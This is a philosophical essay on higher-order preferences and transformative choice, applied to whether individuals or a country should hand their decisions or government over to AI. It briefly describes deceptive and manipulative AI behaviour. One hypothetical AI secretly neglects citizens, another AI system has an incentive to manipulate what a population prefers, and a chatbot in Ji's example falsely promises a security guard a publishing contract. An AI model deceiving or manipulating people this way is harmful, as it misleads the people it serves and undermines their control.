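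- smoking ≻ abstaining
- (abstaining ≻ smoking) ≻ (smoking ≻ abstaining)

The first preference ranks two ways of spending the next five minutes and the second ranks two kinds of person she could be, so they don't contradict each other. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed representing such conflicts this way in 1974, following a 1971 essay by Harry Frankfurt.

To explain free will, Frankfurt describes an "unwilling addict" who takes a drug although he wants to act on his desire to abstain. In a passage quoted in Pomona College course notes, Frankfurt says the addict can meaningfully describe the craving as "a force other than his own". A "wanton", by contrast, can have conflicting desires but has no preference about which one to act on.

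*Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that higher-order preferences matter to a decision only when an action would change or maintain first-order preferences. The smoker's wish to be rid of her craving helps her decide whether to take a medicine that would end it, but not which of two brands to smoke. By the same test, people should consult their higher-order preferences before letting AI run most of their lives, since that might change what they care about, but they needn't do so before letting it book a flight.

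### Using them to choose

Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, describe Anne, who would currently rather travel than have a baby but expects that she would prefer family life if she had one. Following Ullmann-Margalit, she could ask which of these preferences she would rather have. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes someone who prefers to remain childless but would like to prefer being a parent. On this approach, that person should adopt a child.

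Pettigrew describes two rules based on this idea. The simpler is to choose whatever leads to the first-order preferences one most wants to have. This partly avoids the problem of the blank in Paul's table, because the chooser ranks ways of valuing parenthood and doesn't have to put a value on parenthood itself. They still need some idea of how their values would change. The other rule is to value each option by each set of first-order preferences one might have and give more weight to the sets one would rather have, but this requires the value missing from Paul's table.

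### Two answers to the same offer

Imagine a company offers to let its AI system run a customer's work, money and medical care. The company has good evidence that its customers become richer and healthier, and that most of them gradually stop wanting to make these decisions themselves. Ruth and Omar receive the offer, and both currently like making their own decisions.

Ruth wants to remain someone who decides, even if the results are somewhat worse. Her view resembles Amodei's remark that people should often stay in charge even when they make worse decisions. Omar thinks his own love of deciding is mostly vanity, and would like to become someone who defers to whoever judges best.

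Suppose both would value the options as follows, on a single scale from 0 to 10.

| Option | By present values | By the values they would have after years of delegating |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accept | 2 | 8 |
| Decline | 6 | 3 |

Ruth gives her present values a weight of 0.8 and the later ones 0.2. Omar does the reverse.

- Ruth, accepting: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2
- Ruth, declining: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4
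- Omar, accepting: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8
- Omar, declining: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6

Ruth should decline and Omar should accept, although they agree about everything in the table. Neither has made a mistake. Paul would object that nobody can know the 8 in advance, but Ruth and Omar could each reach the same answer as before by the simpler rule, which uses only their views about what sort of person to be.

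Suppose the company adds a clause making the arrangement permanent. Omar has no reason to welcome it, because he wants to defer to whoever judges best, and the system that judges best today may deteriorate or fall behind a better one. If he can't withdraw, he will then have to keep deferring to a system that no longer judges best.

Omar might answer that if the AI judges best, it is also the best judge of whether he should ever withdraw. But it would then be judging whether it should be replaced, and he has particular reason to check that judgment with someone else. He might also fear cancelling in a moment of wounded pride, as an addict fears a relapse. A month's waiting period would protect him from that and still let him leave if he continued to want to.

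### Acting on who one already is

McQueen's version in *Choosing to be changed* relies on a person's practical identity, which consists of their values, commitments and social roles, and doesn't require them to rank their possible selves. The parts of this identity that they endorse on reflection give them reasons to act. McQueen's example is Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is thinking of volunteering at a hospital in war-torn Syria. She can't know what the work would be like or how it would change her. But she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and part of valuing something is wanting to act as it requires, so she has a good reason to go. Similarly, someone who misses a football match to comfort a bereaved friend doesn't need to compare how the two evenings would feel.

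People with different commitments could reach different conclusions about AI. A surgeon who cares above all about patients' recovery has a reason to let AI choose treatments if it chooses better. A councillor who promised voters to use her own judgment has a reason not to hand her decisions to AI, even if it would make better ones.

An obvious worry is that the experience may change the identity the person relied on. McQueen asks why this should matter to someone choosing now, if they can neither predict nor control the change. They can act with integrity by doing what their present values require. This is a good answer for Julia, but less convincing when the change is predictable. Ruth and Omar have been told roughly how they would change, so they can't treat the change as unpredictable. McQueen's answer also satisfies only people who care relatively little about what their future will be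 like, and many people care a great deal.

### What people give up to keep deciding

Ruth is willing to accept worse results in order to decide for herself. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) tested whether real people are too. Participants could keep control of a project or hand it to someone else, and they stated the least effort they would require from that person. More effort gave the project a better chance of success, so this minimum measured how good the odds had to be before the participant would give up control. Participants later put a cash value on lotteries with the same odds but no decision attached.

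Suppose keeping control gives someone a lottery she values at 100, but she will hand over control only for a lottery she values at 115 or more. If she cared only about money, she would accept anything above 100, so the extra 15 is the value she places on deciding for its own sake. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued deciding in this way.

The other party in that experiment was a human, not an AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) examined delegation to AI by surveying 289 American adults who had used it. Each considered nine of 45 tasks, ranging from booking travel to support during emotional distress, and said how much of each task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. People wanted AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of the 2,601 answers and none of it in 16.0%. They were most reluctant about mental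 health and emotional support, where 31.8% of answers were "none". Since 62% of the participants had a positive attitude to AI, the wider public may be more reluctant.

Trust was closely linked to these answers. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust in the AI went with almost half a point more delegation, both measured on five-point scales. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that participants in tasks involving grammar, travel and questions about images also delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate. But in one analysis, they revised these beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted, so people may go on refusing or accepting an AI's help for some time after its performance has changed.

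Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. One participant, for example, wanted an AI to find appointment times but to ask before confirming any. But only 8.8% of the written answers included an explicit request to review, approve or override what the AI did. Participants may have taken the final say for granted, because the question was about how the AI should do the task. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation, gives clearer evidence of why people want control. Many participants who preferred an AI adviser to an AI that negotiated for them said they wanted to keep "full control". The study calls the extra mental effort they accepted in return a "control premium".

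All four studies measure first-order preferences. They show how much people want to decide, or to have AI decide, but not whether they want to be people who care about deciding. These can differ, as when a smoker pays for cigarettes but wishes he didn't want them. Wheeler and colleagues came closest to the higher-order question when they asked whether AI would make life less exciting or fulfilling. People who worried more about this wanted slightly less delegation. But that question is about how life would go, and Omar could expect a less exciting life and still want to become less attached to deciding.

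Researchers could study which preferences people want to have by asking those who like making decisions whether they would take an imaginary course that would make them content to leave decisions to AI. If most were like Omar, the value they place on deciding would be weaker evidence that they should keep doing it.

### Why should the higher-order preference win?

If a second-order preference can override a first-order one, a third-order preference can presumably override the second-order one, and there seems to be no principled place to stop. Pettigrew imagines someone who wishes they preferred Handel to a television talent show, but hates this snobbery and would rather be at peace with their tastes.

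In practice the regress is short, because few people have preferences above the third level. Frankfurt later suggested that it ends when a person is wholehearted, meaning no longer conflicted about what they want to want. Omar may well be wholehearted after thinking the offer over. That would explain why he can stop deliberating, but people can also be wholehearted about things they were misled into wanting.

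Pettigrew's more damaging criticism is that higher-order preferences have no special authority even at the second level. He compares the conflict to a pair of inconsistent beliefs. Someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C must change one of these beliefs, but it could be either. Omar could likewise resolve his conflict by giving up his love of deciding, or by ceasing to think of it as vanity.

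Strohmaier and Messerli consider the replies that people are typically better off satisfying preferences they endorse and that higher-order preferences express what people find meaningful. Both replies seem right about the addict but less convincing for Anne. She might want to be someone who prefers motherhood but, after having a child, find that she is unhappy and that her duties mean little to her.

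The addict may in any case be a misleading example. Knobe (2024) notes in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* that when people hear about a heroin user who wishes she could stop craving the drug, many feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. We may feel this because heroin is bad for her, not because her wish is of a higher order. A woman whose family taught her always to obey might be ashamed of wanting to make her own decisions. Her higher-order preference would be to stop wanting this, but few of us would think this preference a good reason for her to hand her decisions to an AI system.

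So it matters how someone came to have a higher-order preference. Omar's preference gives him a substantial reason to accept the offer if he formed it over years of watching himself reject good advice, but very little reason if he got it last week from the company's advertising. A person can treat a well-founded higher-order preference as an important reason without letting it overrule everything else they want.

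### When the higher-order preference changes too

Like Paul, Pettigrew points out that higher-order preferences may change along with first-order ones. Someone may now prefer to be childless and be glad to have that preference, but after having a child, they may prefer parenthood and be glad to prefer it. They could consult their third-order preferences about which second-order preference to trust, but those may change too. He concludes that this solution is at best incomplete. His own theory gives weight to a person's past, present and future values together.

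The objection affects Ruth more than Omar. If she declines, she will probably remain glad to be someone who decides. If she accepts, she may become glad that she no longer insists on deciding. Each choice would lead to a Ruth who approved of it at both levels, so she can't settle the matter by asking which preferences she wants without also deciding which Ruth's answer counts. Omar already wants to become someone who defers, and if the change goes as he expects, he will still want that afterwards.

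Ruth can reply that her later approval would be an induced preference, one that exists only because she accepted, and that she needn't consult a person who will exist only if she accepts. That is reasonable, but it needs a separate argument. Omar's forecast could also be wrong. He might find after two years that he misses making decisions and no longer thinks of it as vanity, which is another reason for him to refuse the permanent version.

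### Choosing for other people

Omar's wish to become someone who defers gives him, but not Ruth, a reason to accept the offer. She might understand his wish perfectly and still not want to be like him. Her own wish to remain someone who decides doesn't entitle her to stop him from delegating his own affairs.

The difficulty comes with decisions they can't make separately, such as who runs the courts. Even if 90% of citizens shared Omar's wish, Ruth would not, so officials who wanted to put an AI system in charge would need to give her a different kind of reason, such as the number of lives it would save.

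Even then, Omar's wish would support only an arrangement that people could end, because he could keep deferring under it as long as the system judged well.

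## Combining the preferences of present and future selves

Ruth would probably end up approving of whichever choice she made. Pettigrew treats a life as a group of selves who exist at different times and may value different things. He thinks Ruth's present self should choose on behalf of them all, rather than look for one set of preferences to overrule the rest.

For over a decade, Pettigrew could not decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he knew that becoming a parent might change what he valued. This gave him a practical reason to work on the problem. In a 2021 essay, he describes the present self as having the power to decide until it passes that power to the next self. Since later selves will live with the results, the present self should give their values some weight.

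### The rule

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can either train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. At present, police work would frustrate her, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and if she joined the police she would probably come to value conformity more and be content. Pettigrew supposes that her selves would give the two careers these utilities:

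| Career | Present self | Later self in that career |
|---|---:|---:|
| Police | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 |

If the present self has weight w and the later self has weight 1 − w, police work scores 3w + 10(1 − w) and conservation scores 5. Police work scores higher when w is below 5/7. So Aneri can rationally choose a career she would now dislike, as long as she gives her later self enough weight.

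The general rule is to choose the option a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σₛ P(s) × (α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s))

Here s is a life that option a might lead to, and P(s) is how likely the present self thinks that life would be if it chose a. U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities that the selves in that life give to it. The α's are those selves' weights, which add up to 1 and may differ between lives.

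Only the selves who exist in a life contribute to its score. Aneri's later police self would give conservation work only 1, but this doesn't count, because that self will never exist if she chooses conservation. Ruth and Omar, by contrast, judged both of their options by both sets of values.

The rule combines the utilities of different selves but uses only the present self's beliefs. Pettigrew argues that all members of a group want their beliefs to be true, so none can object if the person deciding relies on their own best estimate of the facts, though they could if that person ignored everyone else's values.

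### Scoring a handover

Pettigrew's examples are about careers, children and pensions, but we can apply the rule to AI. Suppose a citizen is considering whether her country should hand its government over to an AI system. She now rates self-government at 8 and a handover at 3. If the country keeps governing itself, her enthusiasm will fade a little and her later self will rate self-government at 6. If the handover happens, her later self will rate it at 10.

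- Self-government: 8w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 2w
- Handover: 3w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 7w

The handover scores higher when w, the weight on her present self, is below 4/9. If she weights her two selves equally, self-government scores 7 and the handover 6.5, but if she gives her present self a weight of 0.4, the handover scores 7.2 and self-government 6.8.

Now suppose that her later self would have given the handover only 6 if the AI had not changed her preferences. The handover would then score 3w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 3w, which is lower than the other option's 6 + 2w unless her present self gets no weight, in which case the two tie. The handover's advantage therefore came entirely from a preference that it had induced.

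She might count part of the change, perhaps because she thinks she would have come to like the arrangement somewhat even without any influence. The table shows how the result depends on how much she counts.

| Later self's utility for the handover | Handover wins if the present self's weight is below |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 4/9 (0.44) |
| 8 | 2/7 (0.29) |
| 7 | 1/6 (0.17) |
| 6 | no positive weight |

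Pettigrew's rule, as it stands, uses the citizen's full 10. Ignoring every induced preference would be too quick a fix. Parents' devotion to their children is also induced, and someone who ignored it might never have a good enough reason to adopt. Aneri would also have to turn down the police job. Anyone who wants to disregard the citizen's 10 needs a test that distinguishes it from parental devotion.

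### Contentment based on a false belief

The rule deals better with people who are content only because they are mistaken. Pettigrew comes to this through a technical problem. The rule can give different answers depending on how finely one describes the outcomes.

Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. As he formed a view of her character, he would generally come to prefer having a child with that character. If he describes the outcome simply as adopting Sophie, all his selves give it 2 and give not adopting 1, so he should adopt. If he also describes her actual character, some of his later selves will have misjudged her, and some of those give −10 to having a child with the character she actually has. With three equally weighted selves in each possible life, adopting then scores 0, so he should not adopt. His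 solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves will ever care about.

This requirement matters for a handover. Suppose our citizen thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI would secretly neglect people like her. Her later self would never find out, so in a survey she would give the handover 10 either way. But she would still care about being neglected, and would give −20 to a life in which it happened. Under Pettigrew's rule, the citizen must combine this −20 with her present estimate of the risk, so the handover is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 to her later self. It then wins only if her present self's weight is below 1/6.

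So she can use Pettigrew's rule to take account of a deception she would miss if she relied on her later approval. She loses this protection if the AI also changes her so that she no longer minds being neglected.

### Why average?

A group could combine its members' utilities in other ways, for instance by taking the median. Pettigrew argues for a weighted average on the principle that a compromise should not be further from the members' views than it has to be.

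Suppose one self values walking at 2 and films at 8, while another values walking at 6 and films at 4. If we plot each self as a point on a graph, with walking on one axis and films on the other, their weighted averages are the points on the straight line between them. One such average is 4 for walking and 6 for films, which is about 2.8 units from each self. A compromise off the line, such as 7 for walking and 9 for films, is about 5.1 units from each. A theorem that goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti generalizes this. If a compromise is not a weighted average, some other compromise is closer to every self. If it is a weighted average, any alternative is further from at least one self.

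The proof depends on measuring distance between sets of utilities as we measure distance on a map. Pettigrew defends this measure with five conditions on what should count as distance. He concedes that no method of combining judgments has every feature philosophers have wanted. His argument supports using some weighted average but not any particular weights, and the weights determine the result in the handover example.

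### Putting two selves on one scale

The citizen's utility of 3 and her later self's utility of 10 can be averaged only if they are on the same scale. Villiger's doubts about translating one person's utilities into another's therefore also apply to one person at different times. Pettigrew credits this problem to the philosopher R. A. Briggs.

Pettigrew measures how strongly a self wants something by the risks it would take to get it. On a scale from 0 to 10, an outcome is worth 7 if the self is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of its best outcome and a 30% chance of its worst. This gives each self its own scale but doesn't establish how values on one self's scale compare with values on the other's.

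Where we set the zero of a self's utility scale can change which option wins. Suppose we subtract 5 from every utility of the citizen's later self under AI. That self would still make the same choices, but its 10 for the handover would become 5. The handover would then score 3w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 2w and lose at every weight. This happens because the later self under AI exists only if the handover happens, so subtracting 5 lowers only the handover's score. In an ordinary group vote, the same people exist whichever option wins, so subtracting 5 from one member's utilities would lower both options' scores equally and leave the result unchanged.

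Pettigrew rejects some obvious remedies. If every self's worst outcome were set at 0 and its best at 1, a person could make lemon ice cream more valuable to himself by imagining worse tortures. We also can't look for outcomes that both selves value equally, because a full description of any outcome will include whatever they disagree about, such as whether Aneri is a police officer.

His own solution, which he calls matching intervals, compares the change in one valuation with the gap between two others. Suppose the citizen now gives 3 to living under AI in her home town and 2 to living under AI somewhere else. Later, she judges that her valuation of each has risen by seven times the original gap between them. Their new values are 10 and 9, which fix her later scale.

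The method relies on a person remembering how much things used to matter to her. A police officer looking back a few years can plausibly do this, but it is less plausible for someone whose memories of self-government come partly from an AI system that now runs the schools and the news. The citizen also has to predict the comparison before making it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul questions whether such comparisons are meaningful in a 2022 review of Pettigrew's book. The encyclopedia cites research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare as evidence that such comparisons are hard to make.

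This doubt is serious, but sometimes a rough comparison is enough. If the citizen gives her present self a weight of 0.6, the handover comes out ahead only if her later self would value it at more than 13.5. She could then decline without knowing whether her later self would value it at 7 or 12. If the weight on her present self were close to 4/9, a small error could reverse the decision.

### How much each self should count

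Pettigrew thinks rationality puts almost no limits on the weights, but he suggests considerations that people might use to set them. Most of these concern how closely a person's present self is connected to their other selves. He takes this idea from Derek Parfit, who argued that we have reason to care more about future selves with whom we share more of our mental lives. For example, I may share far more memories, beliefs and projects with the person I will be next year than with the person I will be in forty years.

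On this view, the citizen may give less weight to a later self whose values AI has altered. With a weight of 0.4 for her present self in both lives, the handover scored higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. If she raises that weight to 0.5 only in the life with the handover, because she would have less in common with her later self there, the handover's score drops to 6.5, below the alternative's 6.8. If the AI changes her more, her later self may assign the handover a higher utility, but she has less reason to give that self weight.

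Counting every self equally would be simpler, but Pettigrew denies that people must do this, because it could alienate them from their own decisions. The result would also depend on how many selves they counted. If the citizen expects to live another forty years and counts one self for each year, her present self has 1/41 of the weight, and the calculation strongly favors the handover. If she also counts forty past selves who valued self-government as she does now, her past and present selves together have 41/81 of the weight, and the calculation favors keeping control.

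Many philosophers would leave past selves' preferences out of the decision. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees. He gives the example of Blandine, who spent years wanting to be a musician but has recently lost interest and taken up physics. Her younger selves stayed in to study while their friends went bowling. If they did so without expecting any return, and she now benefits, he thinks she owes it to them to give their preferences some weight.

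Weights based on connectedness also shift over time, so a person may make a choice now and want to reverse it later. Someone could exploit this by charging them for each change of mind. Economists often treat this vulnerability as a sign of irrationality, but Pettigrew doesn't, since the person deciding at each date has different connections to the other selves. If people can cancel a delegation, each self can at least act on its own weights when its turn comes, whereas an irrevocable handover lets the self who makes it use its own weights to settle the matter for all later selves.

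Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, complains that a theory with so few constraints on the weights offers limited practical guidance. Two people could agree about every utility in the citizen's example, choose differently, and both satisfy the rule. The criticism is fair, though Burri doubts that any decision theory could do much better. The citizen has still learned that she must decide whether her present self deserves more than 4/9 of the weight, and whether to count the 10 at all.

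### Is the later self a stranger?

Paul's other objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as third parties. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the similar criticism that adding up the preferences of a person's "time-slices" ignores the practical unity that makes them one person. Someone who practises the violin every evening is carrying out her own plan, not doing a favour for someone else, so it would be odd to describe her present and future selves as separate parties whose preferences each get some weight.

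Pettigrew can reply that he doesn't treat future selves as complete strangers, since he lets people favour the selves they are closely connected to. He also thinks his view fits how people feel, because he identifies less with his distant future selves and cares less about them. This answers the charge that his view is cold, but not the point about the violinist, who seems to have a reason to practise that doesn't come from weighing one self against another.

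Paul's objection is most convincing when people direct the change themselves. If an AI system shapes the citizen's values for its own reasons, or for its developer's, her later self will be something like a stranger. Pettigrew's picture fits that case better, but the more her later self is like a stranger, the less reason she has to sacrifice what she cares about now for that self's satisfaction.

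*Transformed By Faith* (Chan 2019) takes this further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Chan distinguishes being the same person metaphysically from having the same practical identity, which includes one's central preferences, goals and ways of getting around in the world. Self-interest concerns practical identity, so if a transformation replaces it, the person who chose the transformation does not get the benefits, even though someone with the same body and name does. The citizen's 10 would then go to her replacement.

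Pettigrew's rule can accommodate this by giving a replaced self no weight. The handover would then score 3, while self-government would score at least 6. But few changes replace a practical identity entirely. A new parent usually keeps their language, most of their friends and much of their sense of humour, and a citizen living under AI would presumably keep these too. Chan's objection therefore seems to support reducing a later self's weight in proportion to how much has changed. People may also have good reasons to benefit someone who replaces them, as they do to benefit their children, but these reasons are moral rather than self-interested.

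### The Russian nobleman

In Parfit's best-known example of a person who disowns his later self, a young Russian socialist will inherit a fortune from his aristocratic family. He suspects that wealth will destroy his ideals, and tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If he is right that he would no longer exist, only his present ideals should count in deciding what to do with the money, because the rich man who later wants to keep it is somebody else.

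We may sympathize with him only because we like his ideals. Burri tests this with a pair of pension savers. Fernando now wants to commit a tenth of his pension irrevocably to charity, but knows he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets when he retires. Fernanda now prefers the portraits but expects to prefer charity later. If present values deserve extra weight because they are closer to the chooser, Fernanda should commit herself to the portraits. But Burri thinks she could reasonably give more weight to her later values because they are morally better.

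I think Burri is right that an ideal does not deserve much extra weight just because someone holds it now. If it did, a teenager who would rather die than become like his parents could rightly ignore everything he will want at forty. The young Russian has a better claim because he has thought about what wealth does to people and has a moral reason to resist it.

The same distinction applies to people who now oppose a handover. One citizen may value self-government because it lets people remove rulers who mistreat them. Another may value it because his own group wins every election, and under AI control he might come to care about fair treatment for everyone else. Only the first has a good reason to give her present ideal extra weight. Both have to judge this by their present moral views, which may be mistaken. But their later views might be mistaken too, and AI would have helped to form those.

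### Briggs's alternative

Briggs proposed in 2015 that a person should favor the preferences they actually have over those they would have had in other circumstances, but not present preferences over future ones. This seems a sensible account of prudence. Someone who never learned to sail can ignore how much they would have loved it, but they should save for the retirement they will actually have.

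The difficulty with a transformative choice is that it helps determine which preferences a person will actually have later. Suppose that if the country keeps self-government, the citizen's later self will give self-government 6 and the handover 3. If the handover happens, her later self will give self-government 2 and the handover 10. Her present self still gives them 8 and 3, and she weights her actual selves equally.

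| What happens | Average for self-government | Average for the handover |
|---|---:|---:|
| She keeps self-government | 7 | 3 |
| The handover happens | 5 | 6.5 |

Whatever happens, her actual preferences will favour it. The proposal gives her a good reason to disregard selves who will never exist, but applied this way, it doesn't let her know which selves will exist until she has chosen. Pettigrew avoids this circularity by scoring each possible life by the preferences of the selves in it, then comparing the scores. He then has to put selves from different possible lives on a single scale and include the AI-induced 10 unless something else excludes it.

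### When the selves are different people

Handing government over to AI would affect people other than the decision-makers and their future selves. Several features that make Pettigrew's method attractive for one person do not carry over to groups, even though he borrowed the method from the theory of how groups decide.

A person may favour the selves she feels close to, much as she may favour her friends. But officials are not free to give people in 2080 less weight because their tastes will be unfamiliar, or to give more weight to citizens who think as the officials do. Aneri will also enjoy the career herself if she puts up with a frustrating year at police college, but if older citizens spend their last years under a government they hate so that younger ones can be content, nobody compensates them.

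The number of people also becomes more important. Suppose eight billion people are alive now, eighty billion will live later, and officials count each person equally. The present generation then has 1/11 of the total weight. With the utilities in the citizen's example, the handover wins by about 9.4 to 6.2. If the later people would have given it a utility of only 6 without the AI's influence, it loses by about 5.7 to 6.2. With that many future people, the result depends almost entirely on whether officials should count preferences that AI helped to form.

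An AI government could also raise the average rating without changing anyone's mind. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that AI might shift a society's preferences through demographic change, and that a system could have an incentive to manipulate preferences because less varied ones may be easier to satisfy. If 60% of a population rated the handover 10 and the rest rated it 2, the average would be 6.8. If policies on housing, migration or family benefits gradually increased the first group's share to 95%, the average would rise to 9.6.

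Comparing utilities also becomes harder, because matching intervals depend on memory. The citizen can say how much more she values life under AI than she used to, but someone born after the handover has no earlier valuation to compare with the present one. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, describe a tradition that tries to compare people by asking how someone would rank being one person in one situation against being another person in a different situation. Pettigrew doubts that this works even between one person's selves, since Paul may be right that we cannot imagine having values so unlike our own. Imagining the values of people who have only known AI government would presumably be even harder.

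The case of Blandine does have a counterpart here, because Pettigrew defends the same principle for obligations between different people. In his example, Roshni owes it to her late grandmother, who did hard manual work to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling, to give her wishes some weight. Many of the campaigners who won the right to vote went to prison for it, and some died, mostly without expecting repayment. On Pettigrew's principle, people who benefit today would owe it to these campaigners to give some weight to their wish that citizens should govern themselves. The weight need not be large, but officials who counted the wishes of everyone not yet born and ignored those of the campaigners would have to explain why.

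## Committing oneself where reasons run out

Pettigrew leaves people to decide how much each of their selves should count. Some philosophers accept that no calculation will settle a transformative choice and look for something else that could make it reasonable. Edna Ullmann-Margalit thinks it matters whether people acknowledge that they are making such a choice. Ruth Chang thinks they can create a reason by committing themselves to one option, and Agnes Callard thinks they can act for the sake of a value they have only begun to grasp.

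### Opting, converting and drifting

In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. She asks who is to say whether he decided rightly.

Ullmann-Margalit concludes that a big decision can't be rational in the sense of being the best one available. But "rational" can also mean reasonable, or merely not mad. She is confident that people who make big decisions needn't be mad, but leaves open whether they can make them reasonably. She suggests only that they proceed gradually where possible. According to Oxford University Press, she held out hope that people can make big decisions reasonably.

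Ullmann-Margalit calls making such a decision knowingly "opting", and distinguishes it from picking, which is how people take one of several identical boxes of corn flakes. A lot can depend on a pick, as in an example from an earlier essay she wrote with Sidney Morgenbesser, which Ben-Menahem (2020) recalls in *Changing one's mind*. In it, a treasure lies behind one of two identical doors. Even if we know almost nothing about life under AI, we have more to go on than a coin toss when deciding whether to hand over control irrevocably, because we already know that a society can change its mind later only if it keeps control.

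Two other ways of entering a new life can look like opting from the outside.

| | Believes they have a real choice | Knows how much is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Opting | Yes | Yes |
| Converting | No | Yes |
| Drifting | Yes | No |

Converts feel that they have no alternative, and typically look back on their old life as wrong. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy was converting when he went to live as a peasant. Drifters make a series of decisions that each seem small, and realize only in retrospect how much those decisions determined. She cites a study suggesting that many lawbreakers drift into crime.

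People could cede control to AI in any of these ways. A government that automated benefit claims, then appeals, then the welfare budget might drift into ceding control. Conversion is a less obvious case. Ullmann-Margalit speculates that people who find a big decision hard to bear sometimes persuade themselves that one option is inevitable. This could explain some of the AI industry's talk of an unstoppable takeover, though some of the people who talk this way may simply believe the evidence supports it.

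A parliament that debated a handover for a year, fully aware of the stakes, would be opting. That would be better than drifting, but the parliament could opt either way, so opting can't by itself justify the handover. Ullmann-Margalit sometimes writes as though nothing could. In a passage that Ben-Menahem quotes, she says we make our most fundamental choices "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons". On this view, all our reasons come from within some framework, so we can't justify the framework itself, just as a mathematician can't prove the axioms.

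Ben-Menahem objects that nobody's beliefs are organized like a system of axioms. People became disillusioned with communism, or with life on a kibbutz, because they saw where their ideals had led and disliked it. This seems right, and it means people can have reasons for or against even a change as large as ceding control. But some of the best reasons will appear only once they have seen the results, and by then they may be unable to take control back, whereas a disillusioned kibbutz member could leave.

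### A choice in appearance only

Ji argues that AI can make people think they are opting when they are converting or drifting. In one example, a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts spent months showing his poems to a chatbot. It praised them, offered him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and told him where to meet an agent, but nobody came. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation.

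Ji's more ordinary example is a student who chooses computer science because AI has made it look valuable, while AI is also reorganizing the junior jobs the student hopes to get. Ji thinks the problem is that a ranking or a probability makes a future look more settled than it is. An AI system may be able to estimate someone's chances of finding work as a programmer, but it can't tell them what becoming one will mean to them.

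Ji doesn't measure how often any of this happens, and neither example quite establishes it. A human swindler could have deceived the guard in the same way, and the student might have misjudged the job market without any advice from AI. Ji also treats conversion as a kind of coercion, whereas Ullmann-Margalit's converts only feel that they have no choice and may be under no pressure from anyone. But Ji does identify a danger for a vote on ceding control. If voters had learned about the options mainly from AI systems that ranked them, a vote in favour would look like opting from the outside, and we would have to ask how well they had understood what they were giving up.

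Among other things, Ji wants AI systems to state plainly what prediction cannot settle, and institutions to preserve or repair the alternatives that AI's recommendations have closed off. Institutions could give the student a second chance to train for something else, but nobody could restore a society's old form of government after an irrevocable handover.

### Options on a par

In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) thinks that Paul and Ullmann-Margalit overlook cases where making a choice itself transforms the person. Both discuss choices whose consequences transform someone, like Mike May's decision to have an operation that partly restored his sight after 43 years of blindness. Chang sees no special difficulty in these, because people can learn what they can about their future preferences and then rely on their present ones. But a Hollywood plastic surgeon who decides to give up her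 luxuries and volunteer in a war zone may become someone different in making that decision, before she boards the plane.

Reasons can run out when options are on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Chang tests for equality by improving one option slightly. If having a child and staying childless were equally good for someone, adding a part-time nanny would make having a child the better option. For many people the nanny wouldn't settle the matter, so the options can't have been equal. Tossing a coin would also seem wrong, although it would be a good way to choose between equal options.

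When options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can commit to one by putting their will behind some feature of it, such as the bond between parent and child. The commitment creates a new reason, which may give them most reason to have the child. Someone who doesn't commit can still "plump" for an option arbitrarily, or drift into one because their friends are doing it or because they fear regret. Unlike Ullmann-Margalit's drifters, these people may know that the decision is momentous, but they don't put their will behind the option they take.

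If people could create reasons at will, a mafioso could give himself a good reason to shoot an enemy in the kneecaps by resolving to do it. Chang replies that the reasons we already have get "first dibs", so commitment can decide the matter only after they have run out. A sceptic might say that the prospective parent has merely stopped deliberating, since they could just as well have committed to staying childless. But most of us think that someone who has devoted themselves to a vocation has more reason to continue than a stranger has to begin, even if the work is equally worthwhile for both.

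### Have the reasons about AI run out?

Chang's account supports ceding control only if the options are on a par. A citizen might think that people would be healthier under AI and more dignified under self-government, and be unable to say which is better overall. She then learns that the AI would also abolish tax returns. She is pleased but still can't say which is better, so the options seem to be on a par.

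But ignorance could also explain why a small improvement doesn't settle her choice. Suppose self-government is worth 50 to her and a handover is worth either 80 or 20, but she doesn't know which, or how likely each is. Abolishing tax returns adds 1, so the handover is now worth 81 or 21, and she still can't decide. Villiger lists ignorance as one of four explanations philosophers give for hard choices, along with parity, vague language and values that can't be compared at all.

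It matters which explanation is right. If the options are on a par, Chang says it is a mistake to keep looking for facts that would make one better, and the citizen may commit. If she doesn't know how they compare, one may be far better than the other, and committing to the worse one won't make it better. Since nobody has lived under AI government, ignorance is the much more likely explanation.

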